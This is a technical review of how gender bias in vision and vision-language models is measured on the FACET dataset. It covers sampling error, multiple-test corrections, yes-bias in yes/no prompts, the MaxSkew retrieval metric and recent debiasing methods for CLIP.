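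Most of this uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Increasing the number of men from 200 to 2,000 would still leave a margin of 14 points, while increasing the number of women from 50 to 200 would reduce it to just under 10. FACET's large surplus of men therefore does little to make the gaps more precise.

The next table gives estimated margins for the actual classes. Gustafson and colleagues list class sizes for the whole dataset, and about 42% of the people in it appear in single-person photographs. We assume that this share holds in every class except skateboarder, for which we use the required minimum of 50 women. We also assume a recall of 50%, which gives the widest margin.

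| Class | Recall gap | Men (estimate) | Women (estimate) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer | −21.7 | 216 | 344 | ±9 |
| Retailer | −17.0 | 125 | 99 | ±13 |
| Gardener | 16.4 | 113 | 73 | ±15 |
| Reporter | −16.0 | 128 | 61 | ±15 |
| Craftsman | 13.6 | 333 | 93 | ±11 |
| Nurse | −12.9 | 136 | 227 | ±11 |
| Laborer | 10.3 | 936 | 160 | ±8 |
| Skateboarder | 8.8 | 347 | 50 | ±15 |

On these estimates, seven of the eight gaps exceed their margin, though those for gardener and reporter barely do. The exception is the gap for skateboarders, which could easily be chance. The paper nevertheless introduces its classification results with the question of whether models are better at recognising male skateboarders.

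The true margins could be narrower or wider. At a recall of 80%, they would be a fifth narrower. But the formula treats every photograph as independent, and the margins would be wider if some were not. For example, if a photo company supplied several pictures of the same gardener from one session, the formula would count them as different people, even though they would add little new information.

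### Why the largest gaps are exaggerated

A measured gap is the true gap plus some error. When researchers pick out the largest gaps from dozens of classes, they tend to pick classes in which the error made the gap bigger. Suppose ten classes all have a true gap of 10 points and a margin of error of 10 points. The largest of the ten measured gaps will be about 18 points on average. If someone repeated the test on new photographs, the measured gap for that class would probably be around 10 points.

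Even a perfectly fair model would show some large gaps by chance. With 39 classes and margins of 10 points, about two classes would have a gap larger than the margin, and the probability of at least one is 86%. The largest gap would typically be about 12 points. CLIP's gap for dancers is far larger than this, but its gap for nurses is not.

Small classes are especially likely to show the largest gaps, because the errors in their estimates are larger. Hall and colleagues saw this when they compared how well models recognise household objects on different continents. Many of the largest gaps were for objects with few photographs, until the researchers removed those objects. FACET's 50-person minimum serves the same purpose, but a higher minimum would have excluded even more of the jobs in which women are rare.

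Averaging over classes doesn't solve the problem if it ignores the signs of the gaps. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common summaries of unequal performance are too high on average, because random errors in either direction make groups look more different. They studied one measure across many groups, but the same reasoning applies to two groups across many classes. If a fair model's gaps have margins of error of 10 points, its average absolute gap will be about 4 points instead of zero. Noise probably accounts for some of the 8.9-point average that Lian and colleagues found for a larger CLIP model.

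Lum and colleagues suggest measuring the variance of performance across groups and subtracting the part expected from sampling error alone. When they applied this correction to a widely used income dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

### Intervals and corrections for multiple tests

A confidence interval for each class would have shown which gaps might be noise. Hall and colleagues, three of whom also worked on FACET, published such intervals in the same year for their own tests of CLIP. They used the bootstrap, drawing a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap. They did this 250 times and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

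Bootstrap intervals become unreliable when a group is extremely small, according to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025). *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates performance even for groups with fewer than 25 people, by fitting a regression instead of treating each group in isolation. A similar regression might give a rough estimate for FACET's 14 female bartenders. But the estimate would rely partly on other groups, so it could be wrong if CLIP has a problem specific to female bartenders.

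Intervals for single classes don't account for the number of classes tested. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests. With 39 classes, this makes every margin about 1.6 times as wide. The margin for dancers grows to 14 points, still well below the gap of 21.7. None of the other seven gaps in the table of estimated margins would exceed its widened margin.

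The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows some false alarms but is designed to keep them to 5% of the reported gaps on average. On the same rough estimates, dancer would again be the only class to pass. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes another method, by Cherian and Candès, that uses the bootstrap to set bounds for many groups at once.

A gap that fails such a test may still exist, but these photographs aren't enough to establish it. The 19 significant gender differences reported in a later audit, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, did pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

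Results from other models also make it less likely that the nurse gap is peculiar to one model. Meta's *Evaluating the fairness of computer vision models* (2023) reports gaps for nurses of −16.9 points for DINOv2, which learns from images without text; −21.4 for SEERv2, which learned from Instagram pictures; and −23.9 for OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP. All three did better on women, as CLIP had. Meta chose nurses because the class was among DINOv2's most biased, which may exaggerate DINOv2's gap but doesn't explain the larger gaps of the other two.

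However, all of these models were tested on the same photographs. If the male nurses in FACET are harder to recognise, for instance because more of them appear without scrubs, every model will do worse on them. Testing on new photographs of nurses could rule this out in a way that testing more models can't.

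## Asking generative models to name a profession

Unlike CLIP, which picks a label by comparing scores, a generative model answers in words, so its result also depends on how the researcher phrases the question and scores the reply. In a study published in its final form in November 2025, Wu and colleagues asked nine generative models about the same FACET photographs in two ways. When GPT-4o had to choose from a list of labels, its recall gap was −2.6 points, slightly in favour of women. When it had to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", the gap was 10.9 points in favour of men.

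Part of this reversal is a real effect of the wording, but part probably comes from how the study combined the professions. The yes/no question also has problems.

### Photographs and models

Wu and colleagues used 5,481 photographs of one person each, 3,821 of men and 1,660 of women. They kept 13 of FACET's 52 classes, not including "doctor". They chose these partly because they had enough images and partly because many had shown large gender gaps in the 2023 test of CLIP. The results therefore describe classes in which a gap was likely, and are weak evidence about professions in general.

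Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, were commercial. The other seven were open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, including three versions of LLaVA. CLIP and ViT, an image classifier, served as baselines for the list task only.

### The two questions

The list question asked for a one-word label for the "foreground object", chosen from all 52 classes. The yes/no question asked about a single class, as in "Is there a nurse in the image?", and offered the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". This class was always the one annotators had given the person, so the correct answer was always "yes".

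The researchers also wrote a variant that begins "Do you think the person in the image is", but the main results use only the first version, with one wording for each kind of question.

Generative models don't always keep to the requested format, and may add an explanation or use a word that isn't on the list. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of matching such replies to labels. One searched the reply for the label itself. The other two used a text encoder, from either CLIP or the language model T5, to turn the reply and the labels into vectors, then picked the label whose vector was closest to the reply's.

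For the list question, accuracy can depend on the matching method. MiniCPM-V, one of the open models, got 49.0% of the photographs right with the text search and 66.7% when CLIP's encoder matched the same replies. For GPT-4o, the two figures were 71.7% and 72.0%. The main results use CLIP's encoder, which could introduce its own bias. Its vector for "nurse" is unusually close to "female", so it might match a vague reply about a woman in uniform to "nurse". For the yes/no question, overall accuracy never differed by more than 1.4 points across the three methods, so matching probably contributes little to the gaps there.

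### Overall results

The table shows recall in percent and the recall gap in percentage points.

| Model | List: men | List: women | List: gap | Yes/no: men | Yes/no: women | Yes/no: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.4 | 54.8 | 2.6 | | | |
| ViT | 49.6 | 51.6 | −2.1 | | | |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 73.9 | −2.6 | 80.6 | 69.7 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.7 | 75.8 | −2.1 | 82.6 | 77.5 | 5.1 |
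| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 50.4 | 51.5 | −1.2 | 94.0 | 91.2 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 62.6 | 67.4 | −4.8 | 82.2 | 74.1 | 8.1 |
| ShareGPT4V (7B) | 55.1 | 59.8 | −4.7 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 1.9 |
| ShareGPT4V (13B) | 66.7 | 70.7 | −4.0 | 77.7 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| MiniCPM-V (8B) | 66.8 | 66.7 | 0.1 | 85.6 | 83.3 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 65.6 | 69.7 | −4.1 | 83.9 | 80.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-V (11B) | 59.1 | 60.9 | −1.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 7.4 |

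Eight of the nine generative models did better on women when given the list, but all nine did better on men when asked the yes/no question. Most of the generative models recognised more professions than CLIP did, but their gender gaps were no smaller.

The gaps for the list are less certain than those for the yes/no question. The formula used for CLIP's gaps gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points for both GPT-4o and Gemini. Their list gaps are therefore hard to distinguish from zero, while their yes/no gaps are clearly positive. Four of the open models have list gaps at least 4 points below zero, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

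GPT-4o's recall for women fell from 73.9% when it chose a profession from a list to 69.7% when it was asked whether the correct label applied. So for at least 69 women, it picked the right label from the list but didn't answer "yes" when asked about that label. The option to answer "unknown" probably explains this.

### Results by class

The next table gives the recall gaps for the two commercial models in each of the 13 classes. The last two rows combine the classes in different ways.

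| Class | GPT-4o: list | GPT-4o: yes/no | Gemini: list | Gemini: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | −0.4 | 15.2 | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| Craftsman | 0.4 | 5.4 | −0.8 | 9.2 |
| Laborer | 3.4 | 14.1 | −1.7 | 11.1 |
| Skateboarder | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Prayer | −1.8 | −2.4 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Guitarist | 16.8 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| Singer | −7.4 | 1.0 | −6.6 | −2.1 |
| Dancer | −14.3 | −5.9 | −4.9 | −5.0 |
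| Retailer | −17.2 | −7.8 | −17.7 | −5.4 |
| Nurse | −34.3 | −12.0 | −37.1 | −17.5 |
| Student | −2.5 | 0.7 | −10.0 | −2.7 |
| Gymnast | 8.3 | −10.6 | −3.9 | −10.9 |
| Horseman | −3.0 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 2.2 |
| Plain average of the classes | −3.7 | 1.6 | −5.1 | 0.9 |
| Everyone pooled | −2.6 | 10.9 | −2.1 | 5.1 |

With both questions, all nine models did better on female than male nurses and dancers, and better on male than female skateboarders and guitarists. Wu and colleagues conclude from such results that the pattern of gender gaps across classes is largely the same for both questions.

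The direction of some gender gaps depends on the question format. For horseman, every model has a negative gap when choosing from the list and a positive one when answering the yes/no question. For gardeners, craftsmen and laborers, the direction of the gap varies between models with the list, but all nine favour men with the yes/no question. GPT-4o's gap for gardeners grows from almost zero with the list to 15 points with the yes/no question.

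The nurse gap is the most convincing of these results. When the prompt includes the list of professions, the gap is about three times the ±11-point margin estimated earlier for this class and far larger than the −12.9 points found for CLIP. For GPT-4o, it shrinks by about two thirds when the model is asked only whether there is a nurse. This may be because the list also contains "doctor". GPT-4o may choose "doctor" for some men in scrubs but still answer yes when asked directly whether the picture shows a nurse. Whether "doctor" is a mistake depends on the men's actual jobs, which the annotators also had to guess from the photograph.

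The skateboarder gap is much less certain. FACET probably has only a little over 50 single-person photographs of female skateboarders, so GPT-4o's gap of about 4 points could easily be chance. The agreement of all nine models is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because they were all tested on photographs of the same few women.

### How pooling the classes can create a gap

Pooling classes can produce an overall gap even if a model has no gap in any class. Suppose a model recognises 90% of nurses and 50% of laborers of either gender, and the test set contains 20 male nurses, 80 male laborers, 80 female nurses and 20 female laborers. The model recognises 58 of the 100 men and 82 of the 100 women, so the pooled gap is −24 points.

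The question can also change which professions are easy to recognise. Suppose the same model, when answering a yes/no question, recognises 70% of nurses and 90% of laborers, again regardless of gender. It now recognises 14 + 72 = 86 of the men and 56 + 18 = 74 of the women. The gap has reversed to +12 points, although the model still recognises men and women in the same profession at equal rates.

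This could easily happen with the list question, because several labels on the list fit a laborer, such as "craftsman" and "repairman". A model can therefore choose a label that describes the photograph reasonably well but isn't the correct one. With the yes/no question, the model doesn't have to choose among similar labels, so recall would rise most in classes that have many of them. If men are more common in those classes, men's recall would rise most.

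The mix of professions in the study differs by gender. If every class has the same share of single-person photographs as FACET overall, laborers make up about a quarter of the men and a tenth of the women, and nurses about 4% of the men and 14% of the women.

Wu and colleagues don't say how they combined the classes, but their figures show that they pooled everyone. Gemini answered "yes" 4,443 times, which is exactly the total of 82.6% of 3,821 men and 77.5% of 1,660 women, using the unrounded percentages. Each person counts equally, so larger classes have more effect on the overall percentages.

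With a plain average of the 13 class gaps, GPT-4o's yes/no gap falls from 10.9 points to 1.6, and Gemini's falls from 5.1 to 0.9. Changing the question has a weaker effect on this average, but still moves it five or six points towards men. For both models, the gap moves towards men in 10 of the 13 classes.

Only part of the difference between 10.9 and 1.6 comes from the mix of professions. Pooling also gives large classes more weight than a plain average does, and laborers are a large class with a gap of 14.1 points. To separate the two effects, one would have to give each class the same weight for both genders. That requires each model's recall for men and women in every class, but the paper reports only the gaps. Without this calculation, the 10.9 points are poor evidence that GPT-4o recognises men's professions that much more reliably.

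The researchers checked whether the surplus of men affected their results by drawing random samples with equal numbers of men and women, 20 times for each of three sample sizes. GPT-4o's average gap stayed between 10.2 and 11.3 points. But the gap was very unlikely to change much, because the samples balanced the number of men and women but not their professions. A random sample of the men contains about the same share of laborers as the full group, so its recall will be about the same too.

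#### The F1 scores

Wu and colleagues also report F1, a measure that combines recall with precision. On the list question, GPT-4o's F1 score is 70.1% for men and 43.7% for women. This 26-point gap comes mainly from how the researchers calculated precision.

The published F1 and recall imply that GPT-4o's precision was 68.9% for men and 31.1% for women. These figures are the shares of men and women among its correct answers. The researchers seem to have divided the correct answers for each gender by the correct answers for everyone, but precision should be the correct uses of a label divided by all its uses. By their method, a perfect model would get an F1 of 82.2% for men and 46.5% for women, because the test set contains more than twice as many men. These F1 scores therefore don't measure how often a model applies a label wrongly.

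### Models that tend to say yes

With the yes/no question, recall for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model rises from about 50% to more than 90%. The question is easier, but the model may also tend to answer "yes". Because "yes" was always the correct answer in this test, a model that always gave it would appear perfectly accurate and fair.

Wu and colleagues never asked about a profession that was absent, so they couldn't detect such a habit. POPE, an older test introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), avoids this problem by including questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" both for objects that are in the picture and for objects that are not.

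Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, ran POPE and several harder tests on the same small LLaVA-1.5 model and reported its accuracy and how often it said yes. In the tests below, "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, so these two figures are enough to work out how often it said yes correctly and how often incorrectly.

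| Test | "Yes" when correct | "Yes" when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, absent objects chosen at random | 90% | 9% |
| POPE, absent objects that would fit the scene | 90% | 26% |
| Winoground, captions that differ only in word order | 99% | 92% |

The model's recall is at least 90% in all three tests, but its rate of false yeses ranges from 9% to 92%. The 91–94% recall that Wu and colleagues measured on FACET could occur with any of these false-yes rates. Their question has the same form as POPE's, but telling a nurse from a doctor can depend on small details, and Chan and colleagues found that this model answers yes too often mainly when details matter.

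A habit of saying yes also makes the recall gap smaller. Suppose a model truly recognises a share r of the people in a class and, when it fails, says yes anyway with probability b. Then:

measured recall = r + b(1 − r)

measured gap = (1 − b) × true gap

If a model recognises 70% of the men and 55% of the women and answers yes in 80% of the remaining cases, its measured recall is 94% for men and 91% for women, so the true gap of 15 points shrinks to 3. The small LLaVA-1.5 model had almost the same recall, 94.0% for men and 91.2% for women. It may not have a hidden gap of 15 points, but its measured gap of 2.8 points is no evidence that it is fair.

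The formula assumes the model has the same tendency to output yes for men and women. If it doesn't, a gap can appear even if the model recognises both equally well. A model that labels any woman in scrubs a nurse would have high recall for female nurses, but it would also mislabel female doctors in scrubs, and this study wouldn't count those mistakes.

Other models besides LLaVA have this problem. *VaPR* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL also favoured "yes" on a test with pairs of similar images and questions, even where the correct answer was "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong preferences in newer models that answered text questions without images, some for "yes" and others for "no". To expose this, the paper's baseline uses the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where "yes" is correct and one for questions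 where "no" is, so a model that always says "yes" would score zero.

The same idea would work for FACET. Researchers could ask about each photograph twice, once with the right class and once with a class people might confuse with it, such as "doctor" for a nurse. They could then report recall and the true negative rate separately for men and women. The list question already offers some protection, because a model can't get credit by agreeing with a suggested label.

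### What "unknown" means for the gap

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how it treated invalid answers. Its methods section says that they count as wrong and also that they are excluded from recall, while its section on limitations says only that they count as wrong. The published counts settle most of the question:

| Model | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4,443 | 240 | 798 |
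| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 5,164 | 311 | 6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 4,547 | 103 | 831 |

Each row adds up to 5,481, so the researchers assigned every reply to one of the three options. Recall for Gemini and LLaVA-1.6 equals the number of "yes" answers divided by all 5,481, so "unknown" counts as a miss. For the small LLaVA-1.5 model, recall for men and women implies 5,106 "yes" answers, 58 fewer than the table shows. Depending on which group the missing answers belong to, this could change the model's gap by up to 3.5 points.

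About 77% of Gemini's misses and 89% of LLaVA-1.6's were "unknown" answers. Gemini wrongly denied the profession in only 4% of the photographs. Its gap of 5.1 points might therefore mostly reflect a difference in how often it answers "unknown" for men and for women. The paper doesn't break these answers down by gender, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check with the models' original replies.

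Counting "unknown" as a miss is also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o had to say whether an image of a person on a trapeze showed a gymnast. It answered "unknown" because the activity could be gymnastics or acrobatics. The study scored this as an error, though many people would consider it a good answer.

For a blind user who asks whether a picture shows a nurse, "unknown" is less misleading than a wrong "no". An app could still be unfair if it answered "unknown" more often about women. A better test would report "unknown" answers and wrong "no" answers separately.

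### Asking simpler questions first

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap with a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. GPT-4o first wrote simpler questions for the class without seeing the photograph. For "skateboarder", the questions included whether a skateboard was visible and whether anyone was performing tricks. The model under test answered these questions about the photograph, then received the original yes/no question along with its own answers.

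Recall rose for both genders in seven of the nine models. The gap shrank in seven models, though not the same seven, and grew in the other two. The last two columns of the table show the miss rate for women divided by the miss rate for men; a value of 1.5 means the model missed women 1.5 times as often as men.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Miss ratio before | Miss ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
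| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 7.2 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.1 | 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| ShareGPT4V (7B) | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| ShareGPT4V (13B) | 6.8 | 0.7 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| MiniCPM-V (8B) | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.2-V (11B) | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1.74 | 1.47 |

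The improvement looks less impressive in these terms. GPT-4o's recall rose from 80.6% to 87.3% for men and from 69.7% to 80.1% for women. Its misses and the gap between the groups all fell by about a third, but it still missed women 1.56 times as often as men. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model's gap fell by more than three quarters, mostly because the model now answered yes for nearly everyone. Women's share of the misses fell substantially in only three models, most clearly ShareGPT4V (13B).

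Either better recognition or a stronger tendency to say yes would produce such results. The simpler questions mention objects and clothes typical of the class, which might make a model more likely to agree that the class is present. Wu and colleagues tested the method only with the yes/no question and only on professions that were present, so their data can't distinguish these explanations.

Judging by the counts of individual answers, the method seems mainly to make models give more definite answers. Of LLaVA-1.6's 831 "unknown" answers, 503 changed to "yes" and 288 to "no" with the simpler questions. Its wrong "no" answers rose from 103 to 427, and Gemini's rose from 240 to 623. Recall still improved because more answers changed to "yes" than changed from "yes" to something else. Someone who relies on these answers might not want higher recall if it comes with so many more wrong "no" answers.

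### Newer models

There appear to be no published FACET results for models released in 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their gaps are weak evidence of the size or direction of the gaps in current commercial models.

Researchers still use FACET on generative models, but mostly on old ones. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2023 in *ViD*. They measured whether gendered words in a model's answer, such as "woman" or "he", matched the annotators' gender label. This doesn't test whether the model can recognise a profession such as nurse. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, also from September 2026, includes the somewhat newer InternVL3.5 but mainly studies the models' internal workings.

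Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also concluded that the design of the task strongly affects how much bias a test finds, even when only the faces in the pictures differ. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, they edited the faces in a different set of real photographs to change the people's apparent race and gender. They then had models choose between two people, answer multiple-choice questions about social and economic status, or recommend a salary.

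## Searching for images by profession

Researchers can try to reduce bias in a generative model by changing only the prompt, so that the model answers simpler questions first. For a contrastive model, they usually alter the vectors it computes from images and sentences, and they often evaluate the result with a search test.

In this test, the model ranks images by how well they match a sentence such as "a photo of a doctor", and researchers count the men and women among the top results, often the top 1,000. The count doesn't depend on whether those people are doctors, so researchers can run the test on face datasets that have only demographic labels.

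### MaxSkew

MaxSkew, the usual measure, compares each group's share of the top k results with a target share:

MaxSkew@k = the largest value, over all groups g, of ln( share of g in the top k ÷ target share of g )

Suppose the top 1,000 results contain 700 men and 300 women, and the target is an equal split. The logarithm is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for women, so MaxSkew, the larger of the two, is 0.34. MaxSkew is 0 when the results match the target. With two groups and an equal split as the target, it can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Researchers usually average it over many search phrases.

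The score doesn't show which gender appears more often, since 700 women and 300 men would also give 0.34. A model that returns mostly men for "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse" can therefore have the same average score as one that returns mostly men for both.

Chance alone produces some skew when k is small. In the VisoGender benchmark, Hall and colleagues had models search 20 photographs per profession, 10 with a man in the role and 10 with a woman. Random ordering would give an average MaxSkew of about 0.28 for the top 5 and 0.15 for the top 10. CLIP scored 0.27 and 0.18, which is hardly evidence of bias. Hall and colleagues also used a simpler measure, the men's share of the results minus the women's, and this did show a lean toward men, who made up 58% of CLIP's top 10 on average.

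A large k reduces the noise but can exceed the number of people in a class. FACET contains only 861 doctors, so the top 1,000 results for "doctor" must include at least 139 people from other classes. An equal split would require 500 women, but FACET has only 313 female doctors, so at least 187 of the women would have to come from other classes.

### The gender mix of the pool

Papers set the target share for each group differently. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an equal split, while Lian and colleagues use each group's share of the whole pool. The two targets are the same for Hall and colleagues, because their pools contain as many men as women.

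On FACET, the choice of target can reverse the result. Annotators perceived about 33,000 people as men and 10,000 as women, so a random ranking of these people would return about 77% men. Its MaxSkew would be 0.43 if the target were an equal split and 0 if the target were the gender mix of the pool. The table shows both scores for several results.

| Men among the top results | Target: equal split | Target: pool's mix |
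|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.77 |
| 77% (random ranking) | 0.43 | 0 |
| 81% | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.26 |

When the target is the pool's gender mix, results with no women score better than an equal split, because MaxSkew measures relative over-representation. An equal split raises the women's share from 23% to 50%, more than doubling it, while results with only men raise the men's share by less than a third. Anyone who reports MaxSkew on FACET therefore needs to balance the pool first, or at least state the target and the score of a random ranking.

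Scores from different image pools aren't comparable, even when the target is the same. For searches that named occupations, Hirota and colleagues measured a MaxSkew for CLIP of 0.34 on FairFace, a dataset of cropped faces, and 0.19 on PATA, which shows people in natural scenes. Changing the backgrounds or objects in the images can also alter the score.

### A closed-form method

In March 2026, Lian and colleagues published a debiasing method that needs no training or labelled photographs. It estimates which direction in CLIP's vector space corresponds to gender, then shrinks the part of each vector that lies along that direction.

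To find the direction for "a photo of a doctor", GPT-5 writes a male and a female version of the sentence, each with paraphrases such as "a photo of a masculine doctor". CLIP's text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The method averages the male vectors and the female vectors, rescales each average to length 1, and subtracts one from the other. Both averages contain "doctor", so most of that meaning cancels and the difference mainly represents gender. Some older methods instead remove everything that the vector for "a photo of a doctor" shares with the male and female sentences, including part of its information about doctors.

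The method then splits a vector of length 1 into a gender part of length a and a remainder of length b, where a² + b² = 1. It builds a new vector of length 1 from the same two parts, but with a shorter gender part of length α. If α = a, nothing changes. If α = 0, gender disappears completely, but the new vector is then as far from the original as the method allows. Lian and colleagues choose the α at which two fractions are equal:

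α/a = (1 − αa − b√(1 − α²)) / (1 − b)

The left side is the fraction of the gender part that remains. The right side is the similarity to the original vector lost in the change, as a fraction of what complete removal would lose. The solution is called "closed-form" because a formula gives it directly.

In practice, the method removes roughly three fifths of the gender part, whatever its size. When a = 0.1, α is 0.038, so the method removes about 62%. When a = 0.6, it removes 60%.

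The paper also proves a limit on how much the similarity between an image and a sentence can change. If both vectors have a gender part of 0.1, the limit is about 0.12. This guarantee is weak for classification, where a difference of 0.01 between "doctor" and "nurse" can decide the label. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to measures of task performance such as F1.

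#### Results on FACET

Lian and colleagues used FACET to test classification and ran their search tests on other datasets. The table compares their method with the original CLIP and two other methods, PRISM and RoboShot. Macro F1 is the average of the per-class F1 scores, in percent. The gaps are absolute differences in recall, in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Macro F1 | Average gap | Largest gap |
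|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 70.8 | 8.9 | 49.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Closed-form | 70.7 | 8.3 | 47.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | PRISM | 69.0 | 8.1 | 48.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | RoboShot | 69.3 | 8.5 | 47.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 59.2 | 9.3 | 48.9 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Closed-form | 58.6 | 8.5 | 45.8 |

The method's main advantage over the others is that it barely lowers accuracy. On the smaller ResNet-50 model, PRISM and RoboShot lower macro F1 by more than 8 points. But the method also leaves the gaps almost as large as before. On ViT-L/14, the average gap falls by only 7%, and one class still has a gap of 47.5 points. Four of the seven other methods in the paper slightly widen the average gap on that model.

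Removing three fifths of the gender part changes the average gap surprisingly little. Sampling error contributes to the gap before and after, so no method could bring it to zero. The rest may come from differences between the men and women in a class, such as in their clothes or activities, that male and female versions of a sentence don't capture.

The paper gives no confidence interval for the improvement. It reports bootstrap variances of a few tenths next to each figure, but for a class with 50 women and a recall of 50%, sampling error alone would typically move women's recall by about 7 points. Testing both versions of CLIP on the same images makes the comparison more precise than that, but it is unclear by how much.

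#### What cropping and dropping classes change

Lian and colleagues cropped the photographs to the box that annotators had drawn around each person. This produced 49,550 images of one person each and let them include people from group photographs, whom Gustafson and colleagues had left out of their classification test.

Cropping also removes context, such as a blackboard or a hospital bed outside the box. It may also cut off part of a guitar, because Gustafson and colleagues trained annotators not to include held objects in the box. The model then has to rely more on the person's body and clothes. This could widen the gap if CLIP relies more on gender when other clues are missing, or narrow it if the gap came from different surroundings in the men's and women's photographs. Testing the same people with and without cropping would show which effect occurs.

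Next, they excluded people whose gender was non-binary or undetermined and dropped every class with fewer than 1,000 remaining images. This left 26,834 images in 18 classes, including lawman, farmer, singer and four kinds of sports player. Doctor, nurse and hairdresser were removed. Of the eight classes with the largest gaps in the 2023 test of CLIP, only dancer and laborer remain. The task is also easier with fewer labels, since a model can no longer mislabel a laborer as a craftsman.

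The cut-off was meant to make the results statistically reliable, but it applies to men and women combined. The soccer player class passes with fewer than 50 women, and the repairman class with about 54. The largest gap could easily come from a class with so few women. A minimum for each gender, as in the 2023 test, would have worked better.

### Selective debiasing

Removing gender information is unhelpful when the user specifies a gender. Hirota and colleagues showed this with an image generator after an older method had projected gender out of its text encoder. When the prompt specified a woman in a given occupation, only 58% of the images showed a woman, compared with 100% before the removal.

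Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, therefore try to intervene only where a query needs it. Their method, published in July 2026, briefly retrains part of CLIP for every query. For a text search, it works as follows:

1. It finds the image that best matches the query. It then compares the image's similarity to the query with its average similarity to gendered sentences such as "a photo of a male person". If the query's lead is less than 0.02, the method treats the query as sensitive to gender.
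2. It collects the best-matching images as candidates, 1,024 for a sensitive query and 10 for any other.
3. It gives each candidate a reward for matching the query, as judged by a larger version of CLIP. For a sensitive query, it also subtracts a penalty from candidates of the over-represented gender and gives the others a bonus.
4. It adjusts the text encoder in a few small steps so that candidates with higher rewards move up the ranking.
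5. It ranks the pool with the adjusted encoder and restores the original encoder before the next query.

The method penalizes each image in proportion to its gender's share of the candidates minus one half. If 80% of the candidates are men, the penalty is proportional to 0.3 for each man and −0.3 for each woman. The method estimates gender from an image's vector, using average vectors from a face dataset with gender labels, so it depends on labelled data, unlike the closed-form method.

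#### Results and costs

The table shows the main results for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, with UTKFace as the labelled dataset. Han and colleagues ran the method separately for gender and age.

| | Original CLIP | Selective method |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew for gender on FACET | 0.478 | 0.053 |
| MaxSkew for age on FACET | 0.744 | 0.742 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 68.3% | 70.4% |
| Time per query | 4.5 ms | 111 or 467 ms |

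The gender scores correspond to a fall in the share of men in the results from roughly 81% to 53%, assuming that men were the majority both times and that the mix was similar for every query. When FairFace replaced UTKFace as the labelled dataset, the score fell less, to 0.114, but the change was still large. The three older methods in the same comparison barely changed the score.

A random ranking of FACET would return 77% men. Most of CLIP's score of 0.478 therefore probably comes from FACET's surplus of men, and CLIP itself adds only about 4 percentage points to the share of men. The selective method offsets the dataset's surplus far more than it corrects the model. If the target were FACET's own gender mix, the selective method would score about 0.7 and the original CLIP 0.05.

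CLIP also shows little age bias beyond the pool's own mix. FACET has about 9,000 people who looked under 25, 27,000 who looked between 25 and 65, and 3,000 who looked older. Measured against an equal split of the three groups, a random ranking would score 0.73, and CLIP scores 0.744. Han and colleagues suggest that their method doesn't change this score because age depends on fine facial details, which are hard to see in FACET's photographs. This can't be the whole explanation, since one of the older methods lowered the score to 0.635.

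The higher accuracy on ImageNet comes mostly from the larger CLIP model used to judge the matches. When Han and colleagues used a judging model of the same size as the model under test, accuracy was 68.7%, almost the same as without the method. Applying the penalty selectively affects accuracy much more than the size of the judging model does. In an experiment with age, applying the penalty to every query cut ImageNet accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 70.4% for the selective version.

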